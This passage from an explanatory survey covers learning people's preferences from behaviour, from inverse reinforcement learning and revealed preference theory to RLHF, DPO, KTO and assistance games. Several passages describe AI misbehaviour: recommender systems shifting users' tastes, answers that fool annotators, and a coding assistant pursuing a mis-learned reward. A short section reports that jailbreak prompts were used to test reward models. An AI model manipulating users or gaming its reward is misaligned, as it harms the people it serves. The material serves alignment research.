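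An invented example shows how a small error can do this. A household can put up with building work, which has a disutility of 899, to get insulation that will be worth 1,000 to it in a year. With a discount factor of 0.90, the net value is 900 − 899 = 1, so with σ at 1 the household accepts 73% of the time. An analyst who knows about the 1,000 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer from this rate that the disutility is 909. Suppose a new scheme replaces the future benefit with an immediate one worth 905. The household gains 6 and almost certainly accepts, but the analyst predicts a loss of 4 and a 2% chance of acceptance. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor matters this much because the household's choice depends on a small difference between two large amounts.

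Skalse and Abate also prove that under the softmax rule, or any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce a reward almost as wrong as their scale allows. This is partly because someone who slightly prefers the bus behaves almost like someone who slightly prefers the car. Such an error matters less in practice than on their scale, which ignores how strong preferences are, because a nearly indifferent person loses little if a system gets her preference backwards. The household case is more serious because a change in the rules turns a small difference into a large one.

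The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues mostly study average errors when few quantities are unknown, whereas Skalse and Abate study the worst case when the reward could be anything. Rust's bus study, with its two main unknowns, is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, and a model with a separate adjustment for every road segment is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, provided that the true reward isn't excluded.

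Researchers have since obtained more positive results by adding conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a single reward close to the person's true one explains her behaviour in every environment. This assumption can hold for someone who is slightly mistaken about her task, but probably not for someone whose ranking of doughnuts and cafés depends on how near they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do. If the analyst knows only that they will eventually do about as well as the best strategy, he can learn their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. The paper gets stronger results by assuming softmax behaviour, but notes that this is also unrealistic, because a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact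 value of every action.

### Putting the bias in the model

Evans and colleagues and Peysakhovich modelled bias explicitly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this helps. They used simulated people, since nobody can look up a real person's reward to check an inference. To create each bias, they changed one part of the Bellman equation, for example by inflating the probability of good outcomes or shortening the planning horizon. They tried to infer the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour in small random environments.

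Treating a biased person as rational but noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial guess about her preferences. With the right bias in the model, however, the researchers could often learn more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. This was true of every bias they tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses, but only at some strengths of each bias.

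This is because behaviour reveals goals only if people with different goals behave differently. In the paper's driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver does the same if she doesn't care about speed but starts to overtake on the wrong side if she does, so her mistake reveals her goal. Ordinary noise can help in the same way, as it did with the car owner's 90 to 10 split.

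*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that difficult decisions are also informative. If a doctor sees only patients who are obviously ill or obviously healthy, her decisions reveal little about how she weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment. Her decisions in borderline cases would show this. The paper proves that decisions in uncertain cases can reveal the exact trade-off even if the decision-maker is not optimal.

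To benefit from a bias, the analyst has to know what it is. Chan and colleagues found some evidence that a rough idea is enough. A model with the right type of bias but an inexact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Present bias may be harder to handle, because *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the behaviour of people with hyperbolic discounting generally isn't enough to identify the best plan for them.

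Researchers still propose dual-system models. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could assume people act from habit with some probability and otherwise follow the softmax rule. The habits would partly reflect social norms, so the robot would need to know those norms.

### Learning the bias from data

Choosing a bias by hand can introduce a new mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and an assistant might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

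Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward as inputs and predicts behaviour. In one version, the method has two steps:

1. On tasks where the reward is known, train the network until its predictions match what the person did.
2. On new tasks, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the predictions match.

Another version assumes that the person plans nearly optimally instead of requiring known rewards. Both versions assume that she plans in the same way on similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means some assumptions like these are unavoidable.

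In tests on simulated people, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network. This was true even when some rewards were known. The researchers concluded that systems would need to combine learning with knowledge about particular biases, at least for the foreseeable future. Better networks could change that balance, since much of the loss came from the network's poor planning.

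*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the model of planning and trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The training examples must still come from tasks with known rewards, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration. Researchers can tell laboratory participants what to aim for, but a bank or a social media platform usually can't do this with its users. People may also make different mistakes when pursuing an assigned goal than when pursuing their own.

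### Mistakes as a result of limited thinking

Some apparent mistakes may be sensible ways to save time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) build this idea into the objective they attribute to people in *Inverse Decision Modeling*. In their model, a person maximises her expected utility minus three penalties, for departing from her usual actions, from her default picture of how the world works and from her default way of updating beliefs. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning includes only the penalty for actions.

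Jarrett and colleagues want to describe how people's decisions differ from an ideal. The researcher can specify what counts as a good outcome and then use the records to estimate the rest, such as how flexible a doctor's decisions are or how optimistic her beliefs are. Choosing the goals in advance removes much of the ambiguity about them. But suppose a doctor orders few tests because her patients dislike them. If the researcher's definition of a good outcome leaves out patients' comfort, the estimates will make her appear to respond too little to symptoms.

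## Whether choices show what people want or what is good for them

The doctor who orders few tests because her patients dislike them is choosing on their behalf. Her records are good evidence of what she will do next, but poor evidence of what would be good for her. A system that is meant to serve people has to get from one to the other. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. When people choose, they choose what they prefer.
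2. Their preferences are stable, so they still hold when the system acts.
3. Satisfying people's preferences is good for them.

If all three premises are true, a system that learns from people's choices and gives them more of what they chose will benefit them. Much of the dispute is about whether "preference" can mean the same thing in each.

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) describes a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. By Samuelson's rule she contradicts herself, since she picks nothing over an apple in the first case and does the reverse in the second. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the rule in the same way. Neither guest is behaving oddly, and Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are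 consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims or the norms she follows.

The softmax rule doesn't help. Suppose an analyst watches the guest at ten dinners. She never takes the apple at the five dinners where only one is left, and always takes one at the five where there are two. If taking nothing has a utility of zero and all apples are equally good, the best estimate of an apple's utility is −0.35, a mild dislike. The model then predicts that she will take an apple 41% of the time when it is the last one and 59% of the time when there are two.

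In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) adapt rational-choice theory to social norms by listing, for each menu, the options that a norm forbids. A choice is rational if it is at least as good as every option the norm allows. A guest who likes apples can therefore rationally leave the last one, because politeness forbids taking it. But this explanation works only if the analyst already knows about table manners. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm leave at least one option open, so an analyst who could invent norms after seeing the data could forbid everything the person didn't choose, and any behaviour would count as rational.

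### Choosing against one's own interest

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to the way economists define a person's interests by her choices. Under that definition, an egoist and an altruist both appear to maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen wanted to allow for what he called commitment, which is choosing something one expects to be worse for oneself. It differs from sympathy, in which helping other people makes the helper feel better too.

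Suppose the car-owning commuter would enjoy driving more, but takes the bus on 90 days out of 100 because he thinks it is wrong to pollute. The difference of 2.20 between his utilities for the bus and the car still describes his choices correctly, but it doesn't measure his enjoyment. A bus company that assumed it did would wrongly expect to keep him as a passenger when a clean electric car-share opened.

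The philosopher Daniel Hausman keeps the first premise by defining a preference more broadly, as a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. The commuter does prefer the bus under this definition. But a ranking that includes his duties to other people is not a ranking of what is good for him, so the definition that preserves the first premise undermines the third.

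### What the chooser believed

Hausman also argues that we can infer people's preferences from their choices only if we know what they believed when they chose. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An analyst who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what he chooses to eat next.

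The options on offer can change what people believe. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura retell, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He likes tea as much as before, but he has learned something about his host. Voting raises a related difficulty, because voters choose how to mark a ballot but care about who wins, which no single voter decides. To predict their votes in the next election, an analyst needs to know what they think of the candidates' policies as well as how they voted last time.

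### "Mindless economics"

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to criticisms of this kind in a 2008 essay defending "mindless economics". They argued that utility only summarises choices and that economists make no claims about mental processes. In their view, evidence from psychology or brain scans adds something only if a theory based on it predicts different choices from standard economic theory, and choice data can test those predictions.

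Counting only choices as evidence is a consistent position for someone who only wants to forecast, but it works less well when choice data are scarce. Rust had few records of high-mileage buses, and Zurcher's answer to a direct question, which wasn't a choice, helped Rust decide between models.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must take account of beliefs when they describe a person's options, but maintains that preferences can still be nothing more than patterns of choice. Beck sets out Thoma's two rules: the description of an option should fit what the person believes about it, and it should include any feature the person perceives whose presence or absence would change their choice. By these rules, Sam chose "what he took to be avocado cream", and someone who drinks coffee on most days, but tea before important meetings because it keeps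 her calmer, is choosing among drinks on particular kinds of day.

Beck objects that the second rule reintroduces motives under another name. A feature changes what someone chooses because she cares about it, so an economist who looks for such features is looking for her motives. Thoma could answer that an economist can learn from a large data set which features matter without any theory of why. Machine learning usually works this way, but it can't identify a feature that never varied in the data. If an analyst has only seen the coffee drinker on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises her choices perfectly. Beck points out that this function is still wrong about how she decides, and it will mispredict her choice the next time she has a meeting.

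### Preferences made on the spot

The premise that preferences are stable assumes that people have them before they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often construct them during the decision, from reasons and from values such as health or honesty. They propose modelling a decision in three steps:

1. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her.
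2. She tries to weigh those values against each other, in a way that depends on the situation.
3. She acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

People's preferences have a gap when they cannot weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, without thinking that they are equally good.

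The softmax rule can't represent incomplete preferences. If someone would pick each of two countries half the time, the rule implies that she is indifferent between them, and that an extra benefit worth 1 unit in one country would raise her probability of picking it from 50% to 73%. Someone with incomplete preferences might still pick each country half the time after one offered a slightly higher salary, because the extra money doesn't settle a conflict between freedom and security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies which found that people have incomplete preferences.

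They also accept that this matters little for many everyday decisions. People who buy groceries or plan a journey usually know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so a single utility function is a reasonable model of their choices. The objection therefore matters little for a route planner, but it is more serious for a general assistant that helps someone decide where to live.

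### When the system changes what people want

Preferences also change over time. Some changes come from learning, and a system can allow for these by aiming at what the person would want if she were better informed, for instance about how long the bus takes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that other changes don't make anyone better informed. Preferences drift, and people take up new ways of life or adapt to bad circumstances (a later section deals with preferences shaped by deprivation). The system itself may also change what people prefer.

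Suppose a video service chooses what to show a woman on ten evenings. At the start, an evening of local news is worth 3 to her and an evening of outrage clips is worth 1. After two evenings of clips her tastes change, so that clips are worth 5 and news is worth 1. The service can show her news every evening or clips every evening. Which is better depends on whose tastes count:

| Tastes used to judge the ten evenings | News every evening | Clips every evening |
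|---|---|---|
| Her original tastes | 30 | 10 |
| Her tastes on each evening | 30 | 42 |
| The tastes that the clips produce | 10 | 50 |

A system that maximises the reward she experiences will choose the clips, while one that follows her original tastes will choose the news, which seems right. But if the clips were operas and the numbers stayed the same, the second system would keep her from learning to love opera.

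Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024, using a version of the Markov decision process in which the system's actions can change the person's reward function. They compared eight objectives for the system and found that each one either encouraged some unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. Planning only a short way ahead helps somewhat. In the example, a service that planned one evening at a time would always show the news, because 3 is more than 1. But it would still change her tastes if the clips had appealed to her more than the news from the start.

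The table already assumes that the service knows her preferences exactly on every evening, so a better estimate of them wouldn't solve the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if a system aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, its success can't show whether it respected those preferences or shaped them. To distinguish the clips from the operas, someone has to judge which ways of changing a person's tastes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that this judgement is necessary, but say it isn't obvious how to make it.

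### The inner rational agent

Even someone with stable tastes and accurate beliefs may prefer something that is bad for her, as in the example of the commuter's principles. Mistakes are another reason to doubt that satisfying preferences is good for people. Behavioural economists often try to recover the preferences a person would have had without the mistake, as in the models of the woman at the doughnut shop and the social media user with two selves.

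Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this method assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by human psychology. A cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is. An economist who says that the display sometimes led her into a mistake would have to decide which choices were mistakes. Unlimited attention, knowledge and self-control would correct errors in her reasoning, but they wouldn't determine whether she prefers cake or fruit, or stop the display from affecting her appetite.

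*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* also questions whether an anomaly in someone's choices shows a failure of rationality. The choices of Sen's dinner guest, for example, depend on an apple she doesn't take, and an economist with a list of known biases could easily classify this as one of them.

The objection doesn't cover every mistake. Sam was wrong about what was on his spoon, and would say so as soon as he tasted it. The doughnut case is harder because the woman's detour is evidence that she wanted to avoid the shop when she set out, but at the door she wants the doughnut. An analyst needs a reason to think her earlier view is the correct one. Similarly, if the social media user says she meant to read two posts and read five, that shows a conflict between her plan and her behaviour. Treating the plan as her real preference is a further assumption. It may well be a good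 one, particularly if she still agrees with the plan the next morning, but an analyst can't establish that from session data.

### A test that uses only choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without looking for an inner agent. Their test doesn't require the choices to fit any utility function:

x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available

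The test covers every situation the analyst considers relevant. A situation includes the menu and conditions such as the display order or the time of the decision. If the cafeteria customer takes fruit over a stale roll wherever they are placed, fruit is better for her than the roll. Cake and fruit remain unranked because she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. The doughnut and the café are unranked too, because the woman chooses the café when she sets out and the doughnut at the door.

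The test therefore gives no answer when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. This reflects the disagreement accurately, but it is not much help to an assistant that has to act. Random variation leaves more cases unanswered. The car owner drives on ten days in a hundred, so a strict reading of the test can't rank the bus above the car for him.

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to leave out situations in which the person misunderstood her options. This deals with Sam's wasabi easily, because there is separate evidence of what he believed. The analyst could also leave out decisions made at the door of the doughnut shop, and would then rank the café higher. But the woman at the door understands what a doughnut is, so leaving out her choice requires the same judgement about her true preferences that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised.

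### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use many of these objections to argue against what they call the "preferentist" approach to AI alignment. This approach combines the views that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that rational agents maximise expected utility. It also includes the view that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their preferences added together.

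"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that people's answers are evidence about what matters, but that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role rather than to satisfy those answers. The people it affects should negotiate the standards. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories, so adding up their answers would favour building one. Copyright holders might have a veto under a standard they had helped to negotiate.

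Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest holding a general assistant to the standard of a good human assistant. It would admit when it was unsure what the user wanted, and when she faced options she couldn't compare, it would inform her and leave the decision to her. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and it might refuse a request to harm someone else. It would still have to learn her preferences to help her, but the standard would limit how it used them. A standard for the video service could allow it to suggest an opera openly but forbid it to change the user's tastes to keep her watching, a distinction that can't be drawn from the figures in the table.

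This proposal raises some of the same difficulties when somebody has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive, and the people who negotiate new ones will also rely on judgements that they construct on the spot and that AI systems can influence. A defender of preferences could add that a person's choices at least come from her, while a standard partly reflects what other people think is good for her.

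Papers from 2025 and 2026 have mostly developed the argument rather than disputed it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) agrees with it and traces the use of preferences in training language models back to revealed preference theory. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) turns to "thick" models of value, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the idea of negotiated standards and social roles. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI systems should not follow their sum. If so, this is also a problem for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because people with such preferences might negotiate bad standards.

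### What a click is worth

Whether choices show what people want or what is good for them can matter even to builders who take human data as given and don't claim to know what anyone prefers. It largely doesn't matter to a bank deciding on a loan, because the bank puts its own gains and losses in the formula and assumes nothing about what is good for the borrower. But a platform that ranks posts by clicks and says that it serves its users has to decide how much a click is worth, and that decision takes the place of the three premises.

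Several of the objections therefore apply fully to it. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline is in Sam's position, but her click counts as much as any other. A polite like on a colleague's post counts as much as a like from a user who enjoyed the post. If the outrage clips attract more clicks once a user's tastes have changed, a platform that maximises clicks over ten evenings has the same incentive as the video service to change those tastes. The fixed weights also cannot represent values that a person can't compare.

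The platform avoids the objection to the inner rational agent because it doesn't try to correct anyone's preferences, so it counts impulsive clicks in full. It also can't use Gul and Pesendorfer's defence, because they treat utility as a summary of what a person chose, whereas the platform itself chooses how much weight a reply gets.

A frozen reward model learned from human comparisons can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that the usual methods for training language models fix the preference data when researchers collect them, so the finished model keeps following those data while its users and the world change. Following Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the paper also doubts that the data capture users' preferences in the first place, since the people comparing answers mostly judge whether the answers meet a given standard.

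## Ratings of language-model answers: choices or labels

When people compare answers for a language-model developer, each record contains a prompt, two answers and the one the person picked. Developers use these records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the last of three training stages that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *KTO*. In the first two stages, a developer trains the model to predict text and then trains it on examples of good answers.

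### From comparisons to a score

Let r(A) be the score of answer A. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is the softmax rule for two options, gives the probability that an annotator picks A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. For each comparison it tries to reduce

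loss = −log P(picked answer over rejected answer)

Suppose a user asks which bus goes to the airport. Answer A gives the number and the stop, and answer B gives only the number. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts that an annotator will pick A 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Each pick of A produces a gradient of size 0.27 that widens the gap between the scores, and each pick of B produces one of size 0.73 that narrows it. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick A, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1.

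### From a score to a target

Up to this point the developer has used a choice model. The next step is to train the language model to produce answers with high scores, by maximising

average score − β × (distance from the model before this stage)

The second term keeps the model from drifting into ungrammatical text that happens to score well. In the best solution, the probability of each answer is its earlier probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

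Suppose the earlier model gave answers A and B equally often, and 73% of annotators picked A. With β at 1, the trained model also gives A 73% of the time, so it imitates the annotators. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1. Training then treats the annotators' score as a utility to maximise, and the 27% who picked B have almost no influence on what the model writes. This is good if they picked B by mistake, but bad if they wanted something different.

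RLHF therefore switches from the choice-model approach to the data-as-given approach once the reward model is finished. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, has no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best solution to calculate an answer's score from how much more probable training has made that answer. The score then goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, so DPO relies on the same assumption about how annotators choose.

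### Whose judgement a rating records

Whether a rating is a choice or a label depends partly on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for them. In one, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. A rating given in this role is a label, and the annotator's own taste is a source of error.

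Annotators can also supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. They may be able to supply evidence about a community because they are good at detecting its views, or simply because they are a representative sample of it. In the third role, annotators' judgements have authority of their own.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in all three cases. But if the designers prefer answer A, then in the first role the 27 annotators who picked B made mistakes, while in a representative sample their choices are part of the finding.

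### Judging a decision or its results

The formula needs a score for whatever the annotator compares. When she compares two stretches of behaviour, such as clips of a robot, researchers usually assume that she adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she judges by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, this is

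regret = value at the start − (reward in the clip + value at the end)

where the value of a situation is the most reward obtainable from there on. One of the paper's examples compares a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. With invented numbers:

| Clip | Value at start | Reward in clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 10 | 0 | −50 | 60 |
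| Escapes with a scrape | 9 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

The usual model predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the first clip, because the crash hasn't happened yet. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the second.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid and told them in dollars what each move cost or earned. The workers then compared pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the usual one and 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave people's actual picks a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual picks well.

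The difference mattered more for what an algorithm could learn. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the usual model did, while both always led to it with 181 or more. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the usual model, which did worse than random driving without them.

Knox and colleagues also found an identification problem. If all clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison under the usual model. An algorithm therefore can't distinguish a van that loses 1 per step, and should hurry to its destination, from one that gains 1 per step and should never arrive. Comparisons based on regret distinguish the two, and they prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal which behaviour is best. However, annotators must recognise good decisions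 to make these comparisons, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the algorithm is designed as if they add up rewards. The algorithm then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that shortfall as the reward. Most language-model training avoids this issue because annotators compare single answers, which are one step long. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) expect the choice of preference model to matter more when annotators compare longer tasks.

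### What the annotator expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that the annotator knows what the best continuation is worth. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* replaces this with her own expectation, which may be mistaken. She compares clips by

reward in the clip + what she expects to follow from its last state

Suppose a rater watches two clips of a coding assistant. In one, it writes tests, which are worth nothing in themselves, but she expects 5 in later value. In the other, it adds a feature worth 2, and she expects only 1 in later value. The totals are 5 and 3, so she picks the tests 88% of the time. An algorithm that ignores her expectations will conclude that writing tests is worth 2 more than adding the feature, when in itself it is worth 2 less. An assistant trained on that reward might keep writing tests and never add a feature. *Misalignment from Treating Means as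 Ends* (2025) uses the same formula to study this kind of error.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that an agent can still infer a person's goals, whatever she believes. The formula suggests this is possible because, when two clips end in the same state, her expectations about what follows are the same and cancel out, leaving only the rewards. An analyst who has only a commuter's trips can't make this comparison, and so may have to assume more about the commuter's beliefs.

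### Annotators who disagree

Developers combine picks from many annotators, and the standard model assumes that all annotators share the same preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when preferences differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the picks but is unavailable to the reward model, such as an annotator's income, mood or instructions.

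Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units. But only 20% of customers choose to see it, so an answer that includes it scores 1.39 lower than one that doesn't, and the trained chatbot leaves it out.

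The Bradley–Terry formula gives a difference of 2.20 for any 90–10 split. The car owner takes the bus on 90 days out of 100, and if his variation is noise, the split shows how strongly he prefers the bus. But if 90 people out of 100 always pick the same answer, the split shows only how many people prefer it, so inferring strength of preference from it is a mistake.

With more than two answers, disagreement can even change which one comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to appear, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that, in effect, ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A:

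| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. The paper warns of this incentive to misreport.

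If hidden differences add the same kind of noise to every answer, the ranking learned from comparisons usually matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons, however many there are.

Their remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when annotators disagree. They tested it on a public data set in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers hid which instruction applied, then used prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training, known as jailbreaks. They counted how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

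| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, using the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from cautiously judging each answer by its score near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile). The range alone did not help. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

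The 2026 review lists other ways to model differences between annotators. One gives each annotator a separate rationality coefficient, but the review points out that this is a single number for all contexts. It can represent a careless annotator but not a low-income student who wants different information. More recent work builds separate reward models for individuals or groups, which would help the student if the developer knows which group she belongs to.

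### A training method from prospect theory

Annotators may also depart from the standard model in similar ways. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are more sensitive to losses. In their experiments with gambles, the median participant gave a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used these ideas to design a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. As in DPO, an answer's score is how much more probable it has become during training. The reference point is the average score of the model's own answers. KTO pushes the scores of good answers above this point and those of bad answers below it, using an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point. Answers with scores far from it in either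 direction therefore have little effect on training. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also prevent the model from learning from correct labels that are hard to learn.

In one comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same feedback with KTO and with DPO. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the KTO version scored 53.5% and the DPO version 40.0%. The KTO version still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. On MMLU, another benchmark, KTO scored 58.6% and DPO 58.2%.

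These results are weak evidence that annotators think as prospect theory describes. KTO's default settings give good and bad answers equal weight, which removes loss aversion, and the researchers found that a little extra weight on good answers usually worked best. They judged the method by the quality of the trained model, not by how well it predicted annotators' verdicts. Other parts of the theory did help. Removing the reference point lowered the GSM8K score to 49.5%, and replacing the curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0%. The researchers took a useful shape for their loss function from psychology and then tested it much as Breiman would have.

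KTO also handles disagreement between annotators differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With β at 0.1, a model trained with DPO will still favour B if, before that training, it was more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A. KTO's updates always move the model towards the majority's answer, as long as good and bad answers have equal weight.

### Training people to fit the model

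Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. They tested three methods:

- showing people the summed reward or regret of each clip
- teaching them to judge by one of these measures
- rewording the question

The first two methods brought people's answers close to whichever model the researchers had chosen. Rewording had a significant effect only for some models in some settings. The first method requires the researchers to know the reward already, so they treat it as a proof of concept. Teaching, the second method, is more practical, but its effect didn't reliably carry over to a new task, perhaps because the teaching tired people out.

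The researchers say that their methods leave a person's underlying goals alone and change only how she expresses them. Teaching an annotator the designers' way of judging is part of the job if she is there to extend their judgement. But if her ratings are meant as evidence of what people think, the teaching could remove differences that the developer wanted to find.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which annotators changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them. These annotators were choosing what the system should become as well as which answer they preferred. The researchers conclude that ratings are better understood as survey responses than as observations of stable preferences, so the wording and layout of the questions matter.

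### Keeping the goal uncertain

All these methods end with a trained model whose target no longer changes. An alternative is to keep treating what people do as evidence about a goal that the system doesn't fully know. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function,

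R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

but only the person knows θ, which describes her goal. The assistant has to infer it from what she does.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games change the assistant's incentives in two ways. First, an answer that fools the annotator gets a high score in RLHF, but in an assistance game it gets nothing unless it serves the user's real goal. Second, the assistant has a reason to ask questions. Suppose a user asks for a summary, and there is a 60% chance she wants a short one and a 40% chance she wants a detailed one. If the right summary scores 1, the wrong one scores 0 and asking a question subtracts 0.1, the assistant scores 0.6 on average by guessing that she wants a short one and 0.9 by asking first. But annotators who rate only the next answer may well prefer a summary to a question.

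Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to a reward function that a designer writes by hand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it extends the softmax rule to stated rewards, by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. Suppose her reward for an automated bus deducts 1 point per minute, and she tests it only on streets where the bus can't mount the pavement. The reward works equally well there whether or not she objects to driving on pavements, so it gives no evidence about whether she does. If the bus starts with a 10% probability that driving on the pavement carries a 100-point penalty, a pavement shortcut that saves three minutes gains 3 points but has an expected penalty of 10. The bus will therefore stay on the road, while one that took the written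 reward literally would use the shortcut.

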